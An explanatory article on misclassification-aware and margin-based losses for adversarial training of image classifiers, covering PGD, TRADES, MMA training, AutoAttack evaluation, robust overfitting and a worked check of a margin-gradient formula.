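# Misclassification-aware and margin-based losses for adversarial training

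## Adversarial training and how robust accuracy is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. It alters each training image, within tight limits, so that the current model does badly on it, then trains the model on the altered copy. The basic version applies the same loss function (the quantity that training lowers) to every image. Misclassification-aware and margin-based losses instead treat an image differently depending on whether the model already classifies it correctly, or on how close it lies to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the model's prediction changes. Researchers have proposed several such losses since 2018. The evidence for each is largely its robust accuracy, which depends heavily on how it is measured.

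Ordinarily trained networks are vulnerable to these alterations. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. For an input $x$ that the model correctly assigns to its class $y$, an adversarial example is a second input $x'$ within a distance ε of $x$ that the model assigns to a different class. Most of the work here measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes,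 the perturbation limit ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. Some papers write 0.031, which is almost the same.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated perturbation limit.

### The min-max objective and PGD

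Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, δ the alteration and $L$ the loss. The inner maximization represents the attack and looks for the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images. Training alternates between these two steps for each batch of images.

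Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, so that the loss rises.
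4. Wherever a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

PGD-20 takes 20 steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack on the MNIST network, takes a single large step of the same kind.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale). It reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training made the network less accurate on clean images. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This conjecture helps explain why so many later papers treated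 PGD as a sufficient test.

### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and three kinds of margin

A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit and written $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. It is close to zero when the model gives the true class nearly all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, measures how much a probability distribution $q$ differs from another distribution $p$, and is zero when the two are identical.

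"Margin" has three meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) define the input margin as the distance between an image and the closest altered version that the model gets wrong. This distance is what matters for robustness, but estimating it takes a lot of computation because finding the closest such version is a hard optimization problem.

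The logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the probability margin is the same difference taken between probabilities. Suppose a three-class model gives the scores (3, 1, 0) and the first class is the true one. The logit margin is 3 − 1 = 2. The softmax probabilities are about (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), so the probability margin is 0.844 − 0.114 = 0.730. If the second class were the true one, the margins would be −2 and −0.730, and the negative sign would mean that the input is misclassified. Doubling all the scores doubles the logit margin, while the probability margin can never exceed 1. Both margins are computed from the model's output and neither measures distance in pixels, so a model whose scores change steeply from one image to the next can have a large logit margin and a tiny input margin.

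The main rival to this family of losses was TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into natural error (mistakes on unaltered inputs) and boundary error (inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary). The TRADES loss has one term for each: $\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))$, where $f(x)$ is the model's vector of probabilities, CE is cross-entropy and $x'$ ranges over inputs within ε of $x$. The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image, and the second penalizes any change in the output when an attacker alters the image. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, so their "1/λ = 6" is λ = 6 here.) The weight controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On a small network, raising it from 1 to 5 increased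 robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. On a larger network with a weight of 6, they reported 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.04% for the Mądry model under the same attack.

### Training examples that the model already gets wrong

The formal definition of an adversarial example requires that the model classify the original input correctly, but the min-max objective has no such condition. Its inner maximization runs on every training image, including those the model gets wrong even without an attack, and a standard adversarially trained network misclassifies some of its own training images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) starts from this mismatch and introduces MART, one of the best-known losses of the family.

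If the scores are again (3, 1, 0) but the second class is the true one, the model is wrong before the attack begins. PGD can still push the true class's probability below 0.114, but it has no correct prediction to overturn. The input margin, which is the size of the smallest change that produces an error, is zero. Ding and colleagues point out that its gradient with respect to the parameters is also zero, so it gives no guidance for training. *A3T* (2022) describes misclassified examples as already adversarial in nature. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) sorts the outcomes of an attack into two categories for correctly classified training images and three for misclassified ones.

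TRADES still has this difficulty because its KL term does not use the label. For a misclassified image, the term encourages the model to predict the same wrong class throughout the neighborhood. Only the cross-entropy term pushes the model toward the correct class.

How much this matters depends on how many such images there are, and that number varies. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) cites earlier work in which a model reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training set, which leaves almost no training images misclassified. A large enough network, trained for long enough, can evidently fit nearly all of its training data. That network may not be worth keeping, though, as the results on overfitting below show.

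### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every alteration within the limit. Nobody can try every alteration, so papers report the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. An image may survive that attack because no allowed alteration fools the model, or because the attack was too weak to find one that does. The reported figure can therefore be higher than the true one but not lower. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a single working attack refutes a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

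Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. The Mądry network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. More steps of the same attack do not always lower the figure much, though. When Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on their TRADES model for 1,000 steps instead of 20, its robust accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. A more varied set of attacks later lowered it to 53.08%.

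A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof. Croce and Hein mention one MNIST model with a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Their own attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. For CIFAR-10 at large perturbation limits, provable defenses were not yet competitive with adversarial training in 2020, and papers on these losses use upper bounds.

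The bound is loosest under gradient masking, when a model's gradients are no longer useful for finding adversarial examples. These examples still exist, but PGD cannot find them, so the model looks more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Of those seven, they broke six completely and one partially. Mądry-style adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not rely on gradient masking.

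They also listed warning signs of masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks that don't use the model's gradients beat attacks that do, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed, a larger perturbation limit doesn't make attacks more successful, or attacks with no limit sometimes fail. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than many authors assumed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defense whose masking the checklist fails to reveal. Masking still occurs in newer defenses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found significant masking in one, and a plot of the defense's loss surface, full of places where gradient methods get stuck, was enough to reveal it.

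### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein created AutoAttack to address unreliable testing. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. A model fails on an image if any of the attacks succeeds.

The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, which replaces PGD's fixed step size with an adaptive one. It begins with steps of twice ε, checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising often enough, and if not, halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximizes cross-entropy. The other maximizes a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), targeting each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for any error within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them gives no protection against it. It makes up to 5,000 random changes to the image and checks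 the resulting scores.

The DLR loss deals with a specific failure of cross-entropy. Take the scores (3, 1, 0) again, with the first class true, and multiply them all by 100. The model's decision is the same for every input, but the second class's probability is now about $e^{-200}$, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient of cross-entropy becomes exactly zero, its sign gives no direction, and PGD stays where it started. In its basic form the DLR loss is

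$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{m}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $m$ is the logit margin, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For (3, 1, 0) the loss is −2/3, and for (300, 100, 0) it is −200/300, again −2/3. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes top and bottom alike, and adding a constant to them changes neither.

Measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attack and its loss. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under the full attack ensemble. Another fell from 89.48% with cross-entropy to 0.00% with DLR.

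Across 49 deterministic models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48, including MMA training, the earliest of the margin-based losses covered here. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the published one came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. No single component of AutoAttack would have been enough. The DLR version was the most dependable, and the robust accuracy it gave was always within 12 points of the strongest attack's result, whereas the gap for the cross-entropy version reached 89 points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its figures are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy. However, they are much tighter than PGD-20 figures, and they can be compared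 across papers with some confidence because the procedure is always the same.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Even with a strong attack, the measured robust accuracy depends on which version of the model is tested. Training passes over the data many times (each pass is an epoch), and researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. In ordinary training, the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), then falls while the loss on the training images keeps decreasing. They named this robust overfitting.

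In their replication of the Mądry experiment on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. A TRADES model fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with perturbations limited to 4/255.

The best and last checkpoints of the same training run can thus differ by eight points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is about the advantage TRADES claimed over plain PGD training, and Rice and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when they stopped PGD training early. Their model reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES evaluation, slightly above the TRADES result. Under AutoAttack, the two groups' models later scored a similar 53.42% and 53.08%. A new loss that only delays overfitting will therefore show a large gain at the last checkpoint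 but little or none at the best one.

Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test images lets the test data influence the choice of model. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images instead, and robust accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 53.1%. They also tried standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and several kinds of image augmentation, but only extra unlabeled data combined with early stopping improved significantly on early stopping alone.

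Early stopping also makes the misclassified examples more relevant. It keeps a model from before the network has fitted its training set as closely as it can, when it still misclassifies more of its training images. A loss that handles those images better has more of them to act on at that stage.

Differences in settings unrelated to the loss also make papers harder to compare. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that the TRADES code used a weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the parameters) of 0.0002 while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, and that the two also differed in how they started the attack and how the network normalized its internal values while they crafted adversarial examples.

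## MMA training: a separate perturbation size for each example

Researchers usually choose the perturbation limit ε before training and apply it to every image throughout. Ding and colleagues objected to this practice, arguing that the choice of ε is largely arbitrary. People usually justify a limit by saying that changes below it are imperceptible, but earlier work had found that commonly used limits allow visible changes. A limit that is too small leaves the model fragile, and one that is too large reduces its accuracy. Some images are also ambiguous to begin with and lie close to another class, so a limit that suits one image may be wrong for another.

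Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training estimates the input margin of each training image and trains on a copy perturbed by about that distance. Each image therefore has its own ε, which changes as the model changes.

Earlier researchers had also tried to enlarge margins. Some limited how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes (its Lipschitz constant), since an image with a confident prediction must then lie far from the boundary. Applying the limit only at the training images constrains the network little in the space around them, but applying it everywhere lowers accuracy. Others estimated the margin from a linear approximation of the network at the image, which is often inaccurate at the boundary. According to Ding and colleagues, neither approach had produced strong robustness.

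### The objective

MMA training splits the training images into those that the current model classifies correctly, $S^+$, and those that it misclassifies, $S^-$. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\; d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}\mathrm{CE}(x_j,y_j)$$

where $d_\theta(x,y)$ is the input margin, $d_{\max}$ is a cap on it, and β balances the two sums. With a cap of 12/255, a correctly classified image with a margin of 5/255 contributes 7/255 to the first sum. An image with a margin of 12/255 or more contributes nothing, so training concentrates on the images closer to the boundary.

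Ordinary adversarial training attacks every image at ε from the start, while the cap $d_{\max}$ is only the distance at which MMA training stops trying to increase an image's margin. Ding and colleagues therefore usually set the cap higher than they would set ε. They had no way to know the right value, so they trained models with several caps and argued that the results depend little on the choice. MMA training still requires choosing a size, but that choice should matter less than the choice of ε.

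The margin gives no gradient for a misclassified image, so MMA training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the unaltered image. MART, by contrast, attacks misclassified images too. Once the model classifies an image correctly, the image joins $S^+$ and the MMA loss includes its margin.

### Why the margin is hard to differentiate

Gradient descent on this objective needs the gradient of the margin with respect to the model's parameters. Write $L(\delta,\theta)$ for the highest wrong-class score minus the true class's score at the altered image $x+\delta$. This is the logit margin with its sign reversed: negative where the model is right, zero on the decision boundary and positive beyond it. The input margin is then

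$$d_\theta=\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\delta,\theta)\ge 0$$

and the alteration $\delta^*$ that attains this minimum is the shortest successful perturbation.

In ordinary adversarial training, the set of allowed perturbations does not depend on the parameters θ, so a researcher can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and differentiate the loss there. This fails for the margin, which is the length of the shortest perturbation $\delta^*$ that reaches the decision boundary. If $\delta^*$ is held fixed, the derivative of its length with respect to θ is zero. The parameters affect the margin only by determining where the boundary lies. Margin maximization is practical in support vector machines because a linear classifier has a formula for the distance to its boundary, but neural networks have no such formula.

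The main theoretical result of Ding and colleagues is that lowering the loss at $x+\delta^*$ increases the margin, given a suitable step size. To see why, suppose $\delta^*$ is the only alteration of its length or shorter that reaches the boundary, so the model classifies the image correctly under all the others. If a small update makes the model correct at $x+\delta^*$ as well, no alteration of that length or shorter causes an error, and the nearest error must lie further away.

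For smooth functions, implicit differentiation gives the gradient exactly:

1. As θ changes, $\delta^*$ moves with the boundary, so $L(\delta^*(\theta),\theta)=0$ continues to hold. Differentiating this gives $\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=0$.
2. At the nearest boundary point, the gradient of the length is parallel to the gradient of the loss. Otherwise one could slide along the boundary and get closer to the image. So $\frac{\partial\|\delta\|}{\partial\delta}=c\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}$ for some number $c$. This number is positive, because moving further out at $\delta^*$ crosses the boundary and raises the loss.
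3. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta d_\theta=\frac{\partial\|\delta\|}{\partial\delta}\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}=c\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}$. Substituting from step 1 gives

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta=-\,c\,\frac{\partial L(\delta^*,\theta)}{\partial\theta},\qquad c=\frac{\big\langle \partial\|\delta^*\|/\partial\delta,\;\partial L/\partial\delta\big\rangle}{\|\partial L/\partial\delta\|_2^2}$$

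Proposition 2.1 of the paper lacks the minus sign. As printed, the formula implies that lowering the loss would shrink the margin, which contradicts the remark directly below it. The derivation in the appendix of Ding and colleagues includes a minus sign on the Lagrange multiplier (the counterpart of $c$), but the last line omits it. The error does not affect the method, since the training algorithm correctly lowers the loss.

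A later paper supports the corrected sign. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived the speed at which an image's margin changes during training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,d_\theta=\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the nearest boundary point, $m$ is the logit margin, $\theta'(t)$ is the direction in which training moves the parameters, and $q$ depends on the distance measure ($q=2$ for Euclidean distance, $q=1$ for the ℓ∞ norm). The margin grows when the logit margin at the boundary point grows or, equivalently, when the loss there falls, since $L=-m$.

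### A linear example

We can check the sign by hand in a two-dimensional example. Let the true class's score be $w\cdot x+b$ with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=0$, let the other class's score always be zero, and take the input $x=(1,1)$. The true class's score is then 7. The Euclidean margin is this score divided by the length of $w$, which is 5, so the margin is 7/5 = 1.4. For other values of $b$ near zero, the margin is $(7+b)/5$, so its derivative with respect to $b$ is 0.2.

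In the general formula, the shortest successful perturbation is $\delta^*=(-0.84,-1.12)$, which has length 1.4 and takes the input to (0.16, −0.12), where the score is zero. The gradient of the perturbation's length at $\delta^*$ is (−0.6, −0.8). The loss is $L=-(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)$, so its gradient with respect to $\delta$ is (−3, −4) and its derivative with respect to $b$ is −1. The inner product of the two gradients is 5, and dividing by 25, the squared length of the loss gradient, gives $c=0.2$. With the minus sign, the derivative of the margin with respect to $b$ is −0.2 × (−1) = 0.2, which is correct. The printed formula omits the minus sign and gives −0.2.

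One step of gradient descent on the loss, with step size 1 and only $b$ updated, raises $b$ from 0 to 1 and the margin from 1.4 to 1.6.

The example also shows why it matters where training lowers the loss. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles the score at the original input from 7 to 14, which lowers the loss there, but the boundary does not move and the margin stays at 1.4. At the boundary point, the score stays zero after the doubling, so training can lower the loss there only by moving the boundary.

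The smooth formula in Proposition 2.1 assumes that $\delta^*$ is unique and that both the loss and the norm are twice continuously differentiable near it. These conditions often fail in practice, because most image classifiers use ReLU units, which make the network piecewise linear, and the ℓ∞ norm has corners. In the linear example, the nearest boundary point in ℓ∞ distance is (0, 0), which is one unit from the input in both coordinates. This point is at a corner, where the norm has no derivative because the largest change switches from one coordinate to the other. Ding and colleagues give a weaker result for this case. If a ReLU network has a unique $\delta^*$, some direction in parameter space lowers the loss at $\delta^*$, and lowering that loss increases the margin. The formula from Xu and colleagues does extend to the ℓ∞ norm, and for the linear example it gives a derivative of 1/7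 with respect to $b$.

### Replacing the logit margin with cross-entropy

In practice, the gradients of $L$ turned out to be unstable. The loss compares the true class with whichever wrong class has the highest score, and when the runner-up changes from one class to another, the gradient jumps. It also ignores all the other scores. Ding and colleagues replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation, the soft logit margin (SLM) loss:

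$$L^{\mathrm{SLM}}=\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}-z_y$$

For $K$ classes, it stays close to the original loss:

$$L^{\mathrm{SLM}}-\log(K-1)\;\le\; L\;\le\; L^{\mathrm{SLM}}$$

For scores (3, 1, 0) with the first class true, the original loss is 1 − 3 = −2, and the SLM loss is $\log(e^1+e^0)-3\approx-1.69$. The SLM loss is an upper bound on the original loss, and subtracting log 2 from it gives the lower bound, about −2.38. With ten classes, the two losses can differ by as much as log 9, or about 2.2.

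The SLM loss is never below the original loss, so it reaches zero at the same perturbation size or a smaller one. The size at which it reaches zero, called the SLM-margin, is therefore a lower bound on the true input margin. The SLM loss is zero exactly when the model gives the true class a probability of one half. On the real decision boundary of a ten-class model, the true class is tied with one other class and can have any probability between 0.1 and 0.5. This makes the SLM-margin a cautious estimate, and sometimes a very cautious one. For example, if the model gives the true class 40% and two other classes 35% and 25%, its prediction is correct but the SLM-margin is zero.

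Cross-entropy can then take the place of the SLM loss because the gradients of the two always point the same way:

$$\nabla L^{\mathrm{CE}}=(1-p_y)\,\nabla L^{\mathrm{SLM}}$$

This holds for gradients with respect to both the parameters and the input. PGD uses only the direction of the input gradient, so the attack takes the same steps with either loss. In the parameter update, the factor $1-p_y$ scales each image's contribution. At the exact SLM boundary, $p_y$ is one half for every image, so the factor is also one half. For these images, the substitution amounts to a change of step size in the parameter update. Ding and colleagues could then use cross-entropy for both altered and unaltered images, which they report stabilized training.

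A more consequential simplification is that MMA training adds up the cross-entropy gradients without the number $c$. The exact gradient of the average margin would multiply each image's loss gradient by its own $c$, which is large where the loss surface is flat and small where it is steep. Omitting $c$ doesn't change the gradient's direction for a single image, but the sum over a batch can point in a different direction from the exact gradient, and an update that helps most images may move the boundary closer to others. Xu and colleagues describe MMA training as raising the average margin only indirectly.

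### Searching for the shortest successful perturbation

The theory takes $\delta^*$ as given. In practice, Ding and colleagues approximate it with an attack called Adaptive Norm PGD (AN-PGD), which combines an ordinary PGD attack with a one-dimensional search:

1. Run PGD from the image with an initial perturbation limit, which gives an alteration $\delta_1$.
2. Keep only the direction of $\delta_1$, by dividing it by its length.
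3. If the model still classifies $x+\delta_1$ correctly, the boundary must lie further out along this direction. Search between the length of $\delta_1$ and a set maximum.
4. If the model misclassifies $x+\delta_1$, the attack has overshot. Search between zero and the length of $\delta_1$.
5. In either case, use bisection: test the midpoint, keep the half of the interval in which the loss changes sign, and repeat. The length found this way, times the direction from step 2, is the estimate of $\delta^*$.

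Bisection is cheap compared with PGD, since each test only requires the model's output at one point and no gradient.

PGD looks for a high loss at a given distance, and the direction it finds may not lead to the nearest error. In the linear example, a search that changed only the first coordinate would reach the boundary after 7/3, or about 2.33, when the true margin is 1.4. A successful search can never return a distance shorter than the true margin, so any error makes the margin look larger than it is. With a cap of $d_{\max}=2$, the image in the example would appear to be beyond the cap, and training would stop enlarging its margin even though it is only 1.4.

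Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee an optimal $\delta^*$, but AN-PGD can be replaced with any attack that looks for small successful perturbations. One such attack is decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which they used elsewhere in the paper to measure margins.

### The training loop and the added clean loss

MMA training stores a perturbation length for each training image, starting with the same small value for all of them. In each batch, the algorithm separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. It runs AN-PGD on each correctly classified image with the stored length as the initial limit, so the search begins near the image's last known margin. It then stores the new length and, if that length is below $d_{\max}$, adds the altered image to the adversarial part of the batch.

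When Ding and colleagues trained models on the MMA loss alone, the loss surface around the images became very flat. To show this, they attacked 50 training and 50 test images with PGD at ε = 8/255, kept the attacks that failed, and plotted the loss at evenly spaced points between each original image and its altered version. The curves were flatter than those of a model trained with ordinary PGD at ε = 8/255.

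MMA training relies on its own attack, AN-PGD, to approximate $\delta^*$. PGD is less efficient on a flat loss surface, so AN-PGD finds worse approximations, and training then lowers the loss at the wrong points. A flat surface can also inflate robust accuracy measured with PGD, as in gradient masking.

Their remedy was to add ordinary cross-entropy on all the unaltered images, with a weight of 1/3, and to give the MMA loss a weight of 2/3. Lowering the loss at the original image makes the surface climb more steeply from there to the boundary. With the combined loss, most of the curves were steeper, and the losses at the altered images were lower too. Misclassified images appear in both parts of the combined loss, so their weights add up to one:

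| Training image | Weight on the unaltered image | Weight on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1 | none |
| Correct, estimated margin below $d_{\max}$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct, estimated margin at or above $d_{\max}$ | 1/3 | none |

The margin theory has no clean-loss term for correctly classified images, and Ding and colleagues chose these weights after trying several. The extra term also complicates comparisons with Mądry-style training, which uses only altered images. If an MMA model has higher clean accuracy, the margin objective may be only part of the reason.

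### Fixed-ε training as margin maximization

The same analysis helps explain what ordinary adversarial training does to margins. Fix one image, and suppose that an update succeeds on its own terms, meaning that it lowers the highest loss within distance ε. Call that highest loss, before the update, $\rho^*$. After the update, an attacker has to go further than before to reach a loss of $\rho^*$. Theorem 3.1 relates this distance to the margin, which is the distance to a loss of zero:

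- If ε equals the margin, $\rho^*$ is zero and the two distances are the same. Training maximizes the margin itself.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, $\rho^*$ is at most zero. An attacker reaches $\rho^*$ no later than the boundary, so training maximizes a lower bound of the margin.
- If ε is larger than the margin, $\rho^*$ is at least zero. An attacker reaches $\rho^*$ no earlier than the boundary, so training maximizes an upper bound of the margin.

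Raising an upper bound on the margin does not guarantee that the margin itself grows. In the linear example, the loss at distance $t$ along the shortest path is $5t-7$, which reaches zero at 1.4, so the margin is 1.4. Suppose training uses ε = 2, where the loss is 3, and an update changes the loss along this path to $1.5t-1$. The update lowers the loss at ε from 3 to 2, but the new loss reaches zero at a distance of 0.67, so the margin has shrunk by more than half.

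A lower bound offers more protection, though it doesn't guarantee a larger margin either. With ε = 1, an update that changes the loss to $7.5t-10$ lowers the loss at ε from −2 to −2.5, yet the margin falls from 1.4 to 1.33. The update cannot bring the margin below ε, because the loss is now negative everywhere within that distance.

The theorem concerns the logit margin loss, while ordinary adversarial training uses cross-entropy. To extend the theorem to cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues prove the lower-bound result for the SLM loss, then use the fact that cross-entropy has the same gradient direction as the SLM loss. They conclude that adversarial training with cross-entropy approximately maximizes a lower bound on the margin as long as ε does not exceed the SLM-margin.

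Ding and colleagues predicted from this that training with a large ε should work better if ε starts small and grows, since the early updates would then raise lower bounds. To test this, they trained a CIFAR-10 model, PGD-24, with ordinary PGD training at ε = 24/255, three times the usual limit. Its accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. PGDLS-24, which increases ε gradually to the same final value (LS stands for linear scaling), trained successfully.

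The result is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it. At the start of training, a network guesses nearly at random, so most images are misclassified and have a margin of zero. Any positive ε is too large for them, including 8/255, but PGD training at 8/255 works, so being in the upper-bound case is not enough to make training fail. The theorem allows margins to shrink in that case but does not establish how often they will, or at what ε training will collapse. Increasing ε gradually might also help for the more general reason that it gives the network an easier problem first.

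Xu and colleagues measured the effect on individual margins more directly. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. One came from ordinary training and had 85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The other came from adversarial training and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under PGD-20. They ran one step of adversarial training on each network at ε = 8/255 and computed whether the boundary was moving towards or away from each correctly classified image in the batch. Among images with margins below 8/255, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the network was being trained on those images.

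Theorem 3.1 allows margins to shrink, but it may not explain every case, because it assumes that the update lowers the attacked loss on the image in question. An update computed on a batch can lower the attacked loss on some images while raising it on others, and some of the shrinking margins may belong to images whose loss went up. Choosing a better ε for each image would not remove this conflict between images.

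### Margins during training

Ding and colleagues also tracked margins throughout training for two CIFAR-10 models. PGD-2.5 came from ordinary adversarial training with ε = 2.5, and MMA-3.0 came from MMA training with $d_{\max}=3.0$. This time they measured perturbations by Euclidean (ℓ2) distance because DDN works well for estimating margins in that norm. They plotted the margins of 500 training images as histograms.

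By the end of training, 37.8% of the images (189) had margins below 0.05 under PGD-2.5, and 20.4% (102) did under MMA-3.0. A margin of 0.05 is one-fiftieth of the ε used to train PGD-2.5, so these images had gained almost no protection. Ding and colleagues expected this because fixed-ε training raises only an upper bound on the margin when an image's margin is smaller than ε.

At least some of the gap has a simpler explanation. The share below 0.05 includes images that the model gets wrong without any attack, since their margin is zero. MMA training applies full-weight cross-entropy to those images unaltered, whereas PGD-2.5 trains on them only after an attack of size 2.5 has made them harder. MMA training could therefore reduce the share simply by classifying more of its training images correctly. Separating the two effects would require the margins of the correctly classified images alone,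 or a version of PGD training with the same clean loss added. The comparison also uses a single, fairly large ε, and the theory supports fixed-ε training least when ε is large. Although MMA training is designed to push each margin towards 3.0, about a fifth of the training images remained within 0.05 of an error.

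## MMA under stronger attacks, and DyART as its successor

Ding and colleagues judged MMA training mainly by robust accuracy on test images. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ perturbations and a 28-layer residual network (WideResNet-28-4). They trained MMA models with caps of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255 (MMA-12, MMA-20 and MMA-32) and compared them with models trained with PGD at several fixed values of ε.

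For each test image, they ran ten PGD attacks of 100 steps against the model. Half maximized cross-entropy and half minimized the logit margin. They also tried transfer attacks, which reuse alterations crafted against a different network, taking ten from each of the 31 other models in the comparison. An image counted towards robust accuracy only if the model classified it correctly under all 320 attacks.

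| Model | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 27.27% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 28.28% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% | 26.87% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 3.25% | 28.86% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 29.39% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% | 30.46% |

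The last column averages clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight limits from 4/255 to 32/255.

At 8/255, MMA-32 beat PGD-8 by 0.71 points. That is less than the difference between two MMA-32 runs, since a second model trained with another random seed reached only 45.95%. TRADES was well ahead of both methods at 8/255 and also led MMA-32 at 4/255 and 12/255. MMA-32 led TRADES from 16/255 upwards, by less than two points at each limit. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES model instead of training it, so the comparison doesn't hold the network and training settings fixed.

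The MMA paper claims that MMA training is stable with respect to its cap $d_{\max}$ and balances robustness across attack sizes better than training with a fixed ε. This would make it the better choice when the attacker's limit is unknown. The paper does not claim the highest robust accuracy at 8/255.

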